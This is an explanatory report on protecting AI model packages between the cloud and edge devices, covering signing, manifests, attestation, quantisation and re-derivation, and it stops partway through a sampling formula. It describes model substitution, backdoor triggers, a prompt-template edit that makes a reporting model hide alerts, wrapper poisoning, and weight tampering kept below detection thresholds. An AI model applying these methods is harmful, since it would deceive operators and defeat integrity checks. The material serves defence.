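# Securing AI model distribution from cloud to edge: substitution, backdoors, theft and version drift

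## How models travel from the cloud to devices, and what can go wrong

Edge AI systems run a trained model on or near the machine where data are produced, such as a phone, camera, vehicle or factory controller, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre. Organisations choose edge AI for cost, choice of model, control over where data go, speed of response and the ability to work offline, according to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026).

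A company usually trains a model on large central machines, or obtains one that somebody else trained, and ships it to the devices as a model package. The package holds everything a device needs to run the model: the weights (the numbers learned in training), configuration, preprocessing settings and any code. For a language model, it also holds the prompt template and the tokenizer, which splits text into units. Several parties handle the package on its way to the devices, and each can change it, copy it or fail to pass it on.

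The running example is an invented company with 10,000 security cameras at 40 sites. Each site has a gateway, a machine that stores models from the cloud and passes them on to the site's 250 cameras. Every camera runs a 2 GB model that raises an alert when a person enters a restricted area.

### From the training store to the camera's memory

The company's machine-learning team keeps the finished weights in cloud storage called the training store. The team, the cloud provider's administrators and anyone who has stolen a password from either can write to that storage, and anyone who can write to it controls what the cameras eventually run. If the team started from a downloaded base model, its publisher has also shaped the weights.

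The weights rarely fit on a camera as they are. A conversion step shrinks them, often by quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits), and translates them into a format that the device's software can load. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists LiteRT, Core ML and ExecuTorch files as typical formats on phones. *TinyMLOps* (2022), an overview of running machine learning on small devices, explains that different chips support different operations and bit widths, so one base model branches into many versions, and each retraining means running all the conversions again. Somebody then has to keep track of which optimisation produced which file. Whoever runs the conversion tool controls this step, whether that is the team itself, a chip vendor or a contractor. Conversion produces a new file, so earlier checks on the original file don't cover it.

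The converted package goes to a registry, a service that stores models under names and versions for others to download. Some companies run their own registries, while others use public ones such as Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The registry's operator can change which model a name points to, and so can anyone who can log in to the publisher's account.

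Many systems fetch models by name and check nothing else. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the usual practice in KServe, a widely deployed platform for running models on clusters of servers. At startup, a small program downloads the model from a storage bucket or a Hugging Face page and passes the files to the software that will run them. The address is a mutable reference, meaning that its owner can change the files behind it at any time, and the download is "verified against nothing". If an attacker breaks into the bucket, re-points the version or tampers with the download in transit, the server still starts normally and serves weights that nobody has checked. KServe is data-centre software, but a camera that downloads "the latest version" without checking it has the same weakness.

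A gateway sits between the registry and the cameras, mainly to reduce download traffic. If every camera downloaded the model from the cloud, each new version would require 10,000 × 2 GB, or 20 TB, of traffic. If each gateway downloads one copy and serves it locally, the cloud sends only 40 × 2 GB, or 80 GB. At a site with a 100 Mbit/s line, this cuts the download time from about eleven hours to less than three minutes.

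Commercial products work this way. Microsoft's device-update service has a preview feature called Connected Cache. When a device first requests a file, the gateway downloads it and saves it to disk, then sends that copy to later devices. Where gateways sit behind other gateways, as in some factories, each level keeps a copy on disk. Roboflow's product page *Air-gapped & regulated networks* describes a similar site gateway for computer-vision models. Keeping a copy nearby also saves time. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server with a 2 GB model already on disk gave its first prediction after 11.5 seconds, compared with 30 seconds when it had to download the model again, even though the storage ran on the same machine. With a 140 GB model, the times were 11.7 seconds and roughly 41 minutes.

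Storing a copy of the model on the gateway creates security risks. The gateway's operator, who may be the site's own IT staff or a contractor, now holds the complete model and controls what the 250 cameras receive. Connected Cache also supports only HTTP, which does not encrypt traffic, so an attacker on the site's network could read or alter the file in transit. Even if that connection were encrypted, the gateway's operator could still read or replace the file. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, concludes that updates sent by broadcast or through third-party delivery networks need protection attached to the update and its manifest, because a secure connection cannot provide it.

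In the last step, the camera writes the package to its own storage and loads it into memory. Moran and colleagues separate roles that a small company might combine. The author of an update has no permission to upload it to the server or to start an installation. The device operator makes that decision and uses a "status tracker" to see which devices have the update. Anyone who can physically reach the camera has a separate kind of control. Huang and colleagues add that a model exists on a device in several forms (the stored file, the loaded file and the transformed version in memory), and that protection has to cover all of them. *Sentry*, a 2025 proposal, adds a check at the end of the path by authenticating models and datasets as they enter the memory of a graphics processor.

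### Digest, manifest, signature, provenance, attestation

Five terms recur in every design for protecting this path.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. The function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the file holds one sentence or 2 GB, and any change to the file changes the digest. If a single bit of the camera model flips during download, the camera computes a digest that differs from the expected one and can reject the file. *Wactorz* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents on edge machines. The main machine uses digests to tie each model reference to exact bytes before it sends an agent elsewhere, so an agent that restarts a month later still runs the same model. The check depends on where the expected digest comes from, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the digest published next to it will pass.

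A manifest lists a package's files and their digests, often with version, expiry and compatibility fields. For the camera, it might have one line each for the weights, the preprocessing settings and the list of labels, plus a note that this is version 12 for camera type B. Covering every file matters because an attacker can ruin a model's output without touching the weights, by changing how the camera scales its images. Moran and colleagues list the decisions a device makes using a manifest, including whether to trust the author, whether the file arrived intact, whether the update suits the device and whether it is older than the software now running. They wrote for firmware, the built-in software of small devices, but state that the architecture also works for arbitrary data.

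A signature is a value, made with a private key, that shows who approved a manifest and that it has not changed since. The release team signs the manifest of version 12, and each camera holds the matching public key, so it can check the signature without contacting anybody. An attacker who swaps both the file and its digest now fails, because they can't sign the changed manifest without the private key. However, Kliukovkin points out that anything the approved signer ever signed will pass, including last year's version or a different model from the same team. Pinning prevents this by telling the device to accept only one exact digest, but each release then needs a new pin.

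Provenance is a verifiable record of what went into a model, who made it and which steps they took. For the camera, the record might show that a specific version of a conversion tool, running on a specific build machine, produced the 8-bit file from a full-precision file with a specific digest. Digests alone cannot show that one file came from the other, because the two digests are unrelated.

Attestation here means remote attestation, in which a machine provides a hardware-signed report of the software and, where supported, the model loaded on it. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In the camera fleet, the cloud service could ask a gateway for a fresh report and withhold the key to an encrypted model if the report shows a modified operating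 system.

None of the five establishes whether the model behaves well. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) discuss "knowledge packs", the bundles of documents that an offline assistant searches for its answers. They distinguish whether a pack is authentic and intact, whether it is current, and whether its content deserves trust. A signature over a manifest covers only authenticity and integrity, and the same reasoning applies to model weights.

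### Four failures and who can cause them

Model substitution means replacing the intended model with another that the system still treats as the original. Almost everyone on the path can do this. A signed manifest stops the registry operator, the gateway operator and the network attacker if the camera checks it. It does little against a thief who has taken over a publisher's account that can also sign releases, or against someone with physical access to the camera who can turn the check off.

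A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. A backdoored camera model might detect people correctly in every test but ignore anyone whose jacket has a certain pattern. A gateway operator or network attacker can deliver such a model only by substituting it for the real one, which a signature check can catch. The publisher of the base model and the operator of the conversion tool are more dangerous because they can put the backdoor in the file before the company signs it. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats optimisation as a separate stage partly because a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently after quantisation. An attacker can also add a backdoor after delivery. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign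 model from a phone, alters it, puts it back and then places the trigger on real signs.

Theft means copying the model without permission. *TinyMLOps* distinguishes direct theft, where the attacker obtains the exact weights, from indirect theft, where they extract the model's value by sending it many queries. Direct theft can happen wherever a readable copy exists, and Microsoft gives the examples of stored files and keys, and the memory of a compromised process that holds them decrypted. Signing a file doesn't stop anyone from copying it. Theft can also do harm beyond the lost investment, because someone who has the weights can look for inputs that fool every camera in the fleet.

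Version drift is a growing difference between the model versions devices should run and the ones they do run. It is distinct from data drift, which is a change in the inputs a model receives. Version drift can happen without an attacker. In Microsoft's device-update service, an interrupted download resumes by itself if the connection returns within 24 hours. After that, a user has to restart it, so the device can stay on the old model until somebody notices. An attacker can also cause version drift deliberately, by getting a device to install an older, validly signed version (a rollback attack) or by hiding newer versions from it (a freeze attack).

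Batzolis and colleagues separate updates from first-time distribution because people trust them differently. Updates spread automatically, often with no manual review, so a malicious one travels through a channel that everybody accepts. The table shows what each party could do in the camera fleet if no checks were in place.

| Who | Substitution | Backdoor | Theft | Version drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
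| Someone using the publisher's account | Uploads another model under the same name | Publishes a model with a trigger built in | Downloads private weights | Withdraws or mislabels a release |
| Converter | Returns a different model | Adds a trigger during conversion | Keeps a copy | Leaves out one camera type |
| Registry or gateway operator | Points a version at other bytes | Only by substitution | Copies the stored files | Withholds new versions |
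| Network attacker | Swaps the file in transit | Only by substitution | Reads unencrypted traffic | Blocks updates or replays old ones |
| Device's holder | Overwrites the installed file | Alters the installed model | Reads storage or memory | Keeps the camera offline |
| Nobody | – | – | – | A download stalls or a disk fills up |

### Why the customer has to verify

When a model runs in the cloud, the customer mostly relies on the companies that own the hardware, the platform and the weights, each of which can vouch for its own part. Once the model moves to machines the customer owns, its provider can no longer see whether somebody has modified a gateway's operating system or removed its disk. The customer can see this, and also has the most to lose on site, since the same machine may store video recordings and passwords and connect to the door locks. Microsoft concludes that the customer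 must establish trust in the whole environment before releasing anything sensitive into it.

The provider still has a stake because its weights sit on hardware it does not control. The customer wants evidence that the model is genuine, while the provider wants evidence that the machine is fit to receive it. Microsoft uses provenance for the first and attestation for the second, and argues that both are needed because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Since a machine can also change after it passes attestation, Microsoft suggests treating the release of weights as a lease that expires without fresh evidence. Microsoft sells both cloud and edge products, and its guidance includes no measurements of how well the approach works or what it costs.

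A lease works only if the machine can get a response when it requests renewal. Many edge sites have no permanent connection and must check updates using only what they have stored locally.

### Five levels of connectivity

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose five connectivity regimes, C0 to C4, and specify the update channels each one permits. They do not claim that the scheme is an established standard.

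| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | Cloud, or cloud and device together | Continuous updates that the provider manages |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach | On site, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | Entirely on site | Scheduled synchronisation windows |
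| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Entirely on site | Signed files over controlled channels or media, including approved one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Entirely on site, with everything installed in advance | Manual transfer, for example on removable media, with verification before activation |

The regimes do not form a strict scale, since a C0 site and a C1 site may have identical connections and differ only in where the model runs. Some operators call a site air-gapped if it receives data through a data diode, a device that lets traffic pass in only one direction. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis place such a site in C3 rather than C4, because the link is permanent and no person controls each transfer.

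One fleet can span several regimes. Most of the 40 camera sites might be C1 or C2, with a gateway that synchronises every night, while one at a power station is C4 and receives its model on a USB drive. A connected device can fetch the manifest first and then download the files it lists. For devices that cannot reach a server, Moran and colleagues recommend a single bundle of manifest and content. The size of the update also matters. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis rate full model weights as only marginally suitable for C4 and consider adapters, which are small add-on weights, more feasible. Their rating is a qualitative judgement, however, and a 2 GB model fits easily on a USB drive.

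The likely attacker changes too. In C0 and C1, the main worry is data leaving over the network. In C3 and C4, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expect the decisive risks to come from the update supply chain, removable media, insiders and covert channels. Security warnings also reach these sites slowly. If the company discovers that a signing key has leaked, the cameras at the power station will keep accepting that key until someone arrives with the next drive.

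## Signing the complete model package

The usual way to protect every file in a model package is to sign one manifest that lists them all. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard format for doing this. The format works for models of any size and file type, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The reference tool is model-signing, a free program from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The details below follow *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, October 2025).

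### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

The release team puts the package in one folder and points the signing tool at it. The tool lists the files but skips any left behind by Git, a version-control program, and any others the team tells it to skip. Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's change log, states that the signature file now records what the signer skipped and the verifier can skip the same files automatically. A valid signature may therefore not cover every file in the folder, so the team should read the list of skipped files before each release.

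The tool then computes a digest for each file. It can also split a large file into pieces, called shards, and hash them in parallel on several processor cores. With the default shard size of 1 GB, the 2 GB camera model produces two digests. Some registries offer one model in several file formats, and separate digests let a device check only the files it will use, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

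Next, the tool writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest. The manifest has to use a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, because reordering the list would change the data and the signature would not match. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests computing one root digest over the whole list, so other documents can refer to the complete package by a single value.

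Finally, the tool signs the manifest with a private key and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, such as "model.sig". The model files don't change, so the company can sign a package already in its registry without repackaging it.

The receiving machine works through these steps in reverse. It checks that the signature comes from a trusted signer and matches the manifest. It then computes the digests of the files on its own disk and checks that every one matches its signed digest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running these checks right after the download and again just before loading the model, since somebody could change a file in between. The machine can also apply its own rules, such as refusing models in the pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file.

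A file that isn't in the manifest also causes a mismatch, unless the operator turns on an option to ignore unsigned files. That option is risky on a device, because software that loads models often looks for files by name and may load one an attacker added.

Sigstore's signing tool had a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that made the command-line program report success even when verification failed. An installation script that relied on this result would have accepted a tampered model. The tool's package page still lists it as alpha software, so a team should test that its own installer rejects a deliberately damaged package.

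The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It recommends a second signature at publication to show that the model went through the approved release process.

### When only the prompt template changes

Suppose each site's gateway also runs a small language model that turns the cameras' alerts into an hourly report for the guards. The package has four files, including a prompt template that tells the model to list every alert from the past hour. A contractor who can write to the gateway's disk adds a sentence to the template telling the model to leave out alerts from camera 17. The digests in this table are invented and shortened.

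| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest on the gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f1a… | 4f1a… | Match |
| Tokenizer | b207… | b207… | Match |
| Prompt template | 93ce… | e65d… | No match |
| Configuration | 0d78… | 0d78… | Match |

If the company signed only the weights, the gateway checks the first row, finds a match and starts the model. The signature is valid, but the guards never read about camera 17. If the company signed the whole package, verification fails at the template and the gateway refuses to start the model. The contractor could write the new digest into the manifest, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature. This assumes the contractor can change the model's files but not the program that checks them.

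Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a more elaborate attack of this kind. They left the weights alone and changed two text files around the model: the wrapper script, which builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file with the wrapper's settings.

The attack hides a marker in the wrapper and places two digests in the metadata, one computed from the marker with a secret key and one computed from the wrapper's own text. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both digests and changes the model's answer only if both match. Someone who inspects the metadata sees only digests, with no readable instruction. For safety, the experiment used a harmless change, such as a visible banner in front of the answer.

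Arif and colleagues ran the attack on 15 models, including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5.4-mini, with seven sets of text and image tasks. Without a defence, the altered output appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With partial signing, where a signature covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata, it still appeared in 73% to 82% of cases. The models' underlying answers barely changed. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the tampering.

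These figures probably don't mean that partial signing stops some of the attacks. The wrapper's two checks gave the same result every time, and a signature on the weights can't affect them. Arif and colleagues attribute the lower figures to how applications display, parse and filter the output, which a signature on the weights should not affect either. It is safer to assume that partial signing gives no protection against this attack.

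They also state that signing the whole package blocks the attack "by construction". They infer this from how signatures work and did not measure it. In their scenario, a malicious developer re-uploads an honest model with an altered wrapper. That developer could sign the whole altered package with their own key, and the signature would be valid. Signing therefore blocks the attack only if the user checks that the signature is the original publisher's.

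The attack in the experiment also works only if the secret key is present in the running application's settings, so a real attacker would need some way to put it there. Simpler attacks, like the contractor's extra sentence, need no key.

Arif and colleagues propose a run-time check for companies that want to keep editing the wrapper after release. The check compares the wrapper's digest with a trusted one and logs the result with each answer. It added less than 0.5% to the response time. The trusted digest must still come from a reliable source, such as a signed manifest.

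### Three ways to sign, and which work offline

OMS uses the same kind of manifest for every signing method. The methods differ in what the publisher has to protect and what information the device needs in advance.

The simplest signing method uses a key pair that the publisher holds. The release team keeps the private key and installs the public key on every camera before it leaves the factory. The signing tool also supports hardware devices that sign without releasing the private key, which makes the key harder to steal. Cameras can verify packages offline using only the public key. However, if the team changes its key pair, every camera needs the new public key.

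A certificate chain avoids some of that work. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. The company creates a root certificate, uses it to approve the release team's certificate, and stores only the root on the cameras. The signature file carries the rest of the chain, so the company can give the team a new key without updating 10,000 cameras. The verification command in Maruseac and colleagues' example takes a root certificate but no signer's name. A company that follows this example should use a root that approves certificates for model signing only, because otherwise a certificate issued for another purpose might pass.

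By default, the tool uses Sigstore's own method, which leaves the publisher with no long-lived key to guard. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated build system proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity, and records the signing in a public, append-only log. The verifier has to state which account and login provider it expects, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature.

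The log helps the publisher notice misuse. If a thief signs a model through the release team's account, the log shows a signing that the team did not make, but this helps little if nobody checks. Sigstore therefore tells publishers to monitor the log for their own identity. Companies that don't want their release activity in a public log can run a private Sigstore service instead.

| Method | What the publisher protects | What an offline camera stores beforehand | What the camera cannot learn offline |
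|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's key | The private key | The public key | Whether the key has leaked |
| Certificate chain | The root's and the team's private keys | The root certificate, plus a reliable clock for expiry dates | Whether the company has withdrawn a certificate |
| Sigstore | The login account or build system | Sigstore's trust root, plus the expected account and login provider | Whether the trust root has changed |

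The trust root in the last row is a file with the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. A camera that has this file should be able to verify a model offline, because the signature file already contains the certificate and proof of the log entry. With Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a preview version of the same tool from April 2026, the operator of a private Sigstore service can either register the service once and let the tool fetch later changes to the trust root over the network, or supply a fixed file. A fixed file suits the power station with no outside connection, but somebody has to replace it by hand when Sigstore's keys change. Red Hat's instructions do not describe an offline mode, so a team should test verification with the network cable unplugged.

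The camera fleet could reasonably use both approaches. Sigstore suits the cloud side, where build systems are online and already have identities. A certificate chain is easier for the cameras, because they need to store only one root certificate and can check a package offline. Handling stolen or withdrawn keys on a device belongs to the installation step.

### The cost of hashing large models

Making or checking a signature takes milliseconds, because the signature covers only a short manifest. Reading and hashing the files takes much longer. *Sentry*, the 2025 proposal for checking models in a graphics processor's memory, reports that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters, 8.6 GB) took up to 26 seconds on a workstation's main processor (CPU), depending on the hash function.

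At that rate, checking the 2 GB camera model would take about six seconds, though a camera's processor is likely to be slower than a workstation's. Kliukovkin's server needed 11.5 seconds for its first prediction, and checking the model at every start could increase that time by half. A 140 GB model would take about seven minutes to check. Teams may be tempted to check a model only once, after download, and then assume that the copy on disk hasn't changed.

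*Sentry* reduces this overhead by hashing the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) after they have arrived in its memory. Each step of ordinary hashing depends on the result of the previous one, so it makes poor use of a GPU, which can run thousands of operations at once. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then combines the resulting digests into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, repeatedly, until one digest remains.

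A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, which complicates signing. One version of Sentry first copies them into a single contiguous block, which requires another 8.6 GB of memory for GPT2-XL. A second version reads each layer in place, needs only 54 MB extra, and was the fastest in most tests. A third computes a digest for every layer, which takes longer but lets a team confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

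The GPU's largest speed-up over the CPU was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, the speed-up on the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The CPU baseline also hashed each model sequentially, whereas the shards in model-signing let several cores hash in parallel, so the gap may be smaller in practice. A company without suitable GPUs can save a lot of time by choosing a hash function that its devices' processors accelerate.

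Sentry also has limits for edge devices. It supports only NVIDIA GPUs, which many cameras don't have, and its tests covered models only up to 1.6 billion parameters. The publisher has to sign the digest from Sentry's tree, because that digest differs from the file's ordinary one. Sentry's model check covers only the weights. In the four-file example, it would catch a change to the weights between disk and memory but miss the contractor's edit to the prompt template, so the gateway would still need to check the other files.

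### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a whole package proves that the files on the machine match the signed manifest at the moment of the check, and that whoever signed the manifest controlled the expected key or account. The Coalition for Secure AI describes this as a guarantee that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. The guarantee does not cover changes before or after that period, so a model trained on poisoned data and then signed will still pass verification.

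The same guide treats each signature as a claim by a named party. The claim may be about the model's digest, how the model was made, or a property such as a test score. Suppose the release team signs a statement that version 12 detects 98% of people. A customer can verify that the team made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but the signature doesn't show that the figure is correct. If the figure is wrong, the customer knows whose claims to distrust in future.

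An OMS signature covers only the model's files and their digests. Maruseac and colleagues describe optional fields for further information, but support for them was still to come when the format was released. Provenance records and lists of the data and software that went into a model are separate signed documents.

This leaves several questions that a company has to answer in other ways:

- Does the model behave well, and is it free of backdoors?
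- Is this the newest version, and did the team intend it for this type of camera?
- Was the person who used the key or account authorised to release the model?
- Has anyone copied the weights?

The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a distributor altering a model. This is true only when the recipient checks the signature and knows which publisher to expect.

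### Who signs models, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses OMS and marks the models with a "Signed" badge. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature does not protect the model between training and signing.

Customers have to verify the signature themselves, because downloading the model doesn't check it. NVIDIA tells them to install model-signing, download the model and signature with separate commands, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate and run the check. The certificate also comes from NGC's servers, so an attacker who controlled them could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company can reduce this risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through another channel and keeping its own copy.

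Google helped develop OMS and wants to make signing easier. Google (2025) announced plans to build the tool into the upload process of model registries and into machine-learning frameworks, ideally so that developers would not need to change their training code. It is unclear how far these plans have progressed.

There is less evidence about Hugging Face, but it doesn't suggest that users can rely on signatures there. Arif and colleagues write that open hosting platforms do not uniformly enforce signatures, and that publishers on them rarely sign whole packages. They uploaded their tampered application to Hugging Face Spaces, the site's service for demonstrations, and received no security warning. They tested only one application, with a harmless banner, so the result is weak evidence of how the site would treat a more dangerous file.

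Use of the signing tool also appears to be low. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists 1,584 downloads a week on its *model-signing* page. This count is rough because it can include automated tests and miss companies that keep their own copies of the tool, but it is very small next to the number of models on Hugging Face.

A company therefore can't assume that a model it downloads has a signature, or that its software will check one. It has to build the check into its own intake process and decide what to do with unsigned models. It can, for example, record an unsigned model's digests in a manifest at the first download and sign the manifest with its own key. This will reveal any later change, but not tampering before the download. Even a signed model from NVIDIA needs a new signature before it goes to the cameras, because converting it for the cameras' chips creates files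 that NVIDIA never signed.

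## Tracing a compressed model back to its signed source

Publishers who sign a model usually sign its full-precision weights, but many devices run a smaller, quantised file. Suppose the company chooses a small language model to write the hourly reports on the site gateways, and the model's publisher signs the 16-bit weights. Those weights don't fit in the gateways' memory, so the team downloads an unsigned 4-bit version that a volunteer made and uploaded to Hugging Face.

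*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how often an outsider could trace a compressed model back to its signed source by repeating the conversion. It studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers.

### What goes into a conversion

In Liu and Tsai's notation, a conversion is

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the conversion procedure and Q is the quantised file it produces. The inputs are:

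- **W**, the full-precision weights. For GGUF, this is usually a 16-bit file that the converter made from the original publisher's weights.
- **θ** (theta), the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor (a table of weights inside the model). A label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for a mostly 4-bit recipe.
- **C**, the calibration input. The converter runs the model on sample text and records how much each weight matters. In llama.cpp, the resulting file is called an importance matrix, or imatrix.
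- **M**, everything in the file other than weights, such as the tokenizer, the prompt template and descriptive metadata.
- **E**, the environment, which includes the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic.

Valid signatures on the source model W and the compressed model Q don't show that Q came from W. The volunteer could add a backdoor during conversion and then sign the result, and both that signature and the publisher's signature on W would be valid.

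To establish the link, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and check that the new file has the same digest as Q. This process, called re-derivation, follows the practice of reproducible builds in ordinary software, where independent parties recompile a program and compare the results. According to Liu and Tsai, more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass such a test. Re-derivation works only if honest conversions of the same inputs always produce exactly the same file, and model conversions often don't.

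### Why two honest conversions can differ

GGUF's main 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks. Each weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code, and each block stores a scale. The device recovers an approximate weight by multiplying the code by the scale and applying an offset. The conversion program chooses the scale by trying several candidates and keeping the one with the smallest error.

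When two candidate scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference in arithmetic can change which one is chosen, which changes the codes in that block. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a computer that keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.7 gives 1.7 − 1.7 = 0 when rounded twice, but 1.69 − 1.7 = −0.01 when rounded once.

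Combining a multiplication and an addition into one operation is called floating-point contraction, and the compiler decides whether to do it. Liu and Tsai converted one model into four formats on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Each machine produced the same file every time it repeated a conversion, but three of the four formats differed between the machines. When Liu and Tsai turned contraction off with a single compiler setting, all four formats matched.

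The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The measurement covered only one model in one format. A llama.cpp contributor had already found the cause and proposed making the setting the default, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

### How many popular files can an outsider rebuild?

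For their census, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and the calibration input, and whether the publisher had recorded the converter's version and the build environment.

None of the 198 passed. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so the researchers also searched the model cards, the description pages that publishers write. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp version used for the conversion, but none included the compiler, processor type or contraction setting.

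The source material was easier to find. The full-precision weights and any calibration input were public for 148 repositories (75%). That count is generous because it accepts the declared base model's weights even if the publisher fine-tuned the model before converting it. Only 111 repositories included their own full-precision file.

The result of 0 out of 198 therefore describes what publishers record, and doesn't mean that nobody could rebuild the files. For 44 of the files, the study did not establish that the environment affects the output. The next experiment also showed that a verifier can rebuild at least three of the files by guessing the environment.

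Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most, so other publishers' files would probably be harder to rebuild. They reproduced one of the eight using only the model cards. They then supplied two missing settings: the exact recipe for each tensor, which they read from the published file, and the contraction setting. The table shows how many tensors matched.

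| Model and format | x86, card only | x86, settings supplied | arm64, settings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | **335 of 335** | **335 of 335** |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | **335 of 335** | **335 of 335** |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | **441 of 441** | **441 of 441** |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | **335 of 335** | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | **335 of 335** | 334 of 335 |
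| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | **441 of 441** | **441 of 441** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | **339 of 339** | **339 of 339** | **339 of 339** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |

With the settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the arm64 failures are harmless. In each, one tensor contains all-zero blocks, which x86 and arm64 processors encode differently.

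The failure in the last row is more serious. The publisher made that file with an older version of llama.cpp, which compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. The researchers tried six configurations, but none reproduced the published file. The file may really have been made from the signed model, but an outsider has no way to verify that.

A quantised model's label often leaves out part of the recipe needed to rebuild it. The publisher offers 23 quantised versions of the smallest model. None could be rebuilt from its label alone, but all 23 matched on x86 when rebuilt with the full recipe. A 4-bit model from IBM's Granite family showed the same pattern.

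They also tried to recompute the imatrix from the sample text the publisher had linked. None of its 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the recomputed imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to share the exact imatrix and record its digest.

Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp can write local file paths into the metadata. The metadata also contains the prompt template, so a team that copies this procedure has to compare the template separately, or it could miss a change like the contractor's extra sentence about camera 17.

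### Tampering that looks like normal variation

If honest conversions differ slightly, a verifier might accept small differences and reject large ones. Liu and Tsai tested whether that would be safe.

On the arm64 machine, leaving contraction on changed about 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model. The typical change was 0.014 standard deviations, measured across the weights in the same tensor. Deliberately moving a code up or down by one step typically changed a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. A simple test for deliberate changes can therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

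The test works less well when the verifier doesn't know which environment the converter used, because the test must then allow for the variation between all plausible environments. In a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights, an attacker could then scatter about two million one-step changes without exceeding the limit. If the verifier knows the environment but can't reproduce it, the number falls to about 200,000.

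Random changes like these may have little effect, but an attacker can also choose changes carefully. In one demonstration, the researchers altered only the weights that represent a single word and kept every change below the 0.1 threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of three prompts, and none of their statistical tests detected it. They conclude that a verifier should require an exact match, which would expose a single changed weight.

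### Checking a random sample of blocks

Checking a few blocks at random may take less computation than repeating the whole conversion. The converter would first commit to the finished file, for example with a Merkle tree over its blocks, so it couldn't change them after learning which ones the verifier picked. The verifier would then convert the chosen blocks itself and compare the results.

Suppose a file has 1,000 blocks and an attacker has altered 10. A randomly chosen block is clean with probability 0.99. If the verifier may pick the same block more than once, the chance that k checks find at least one altered block is

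1 − 0.99^k

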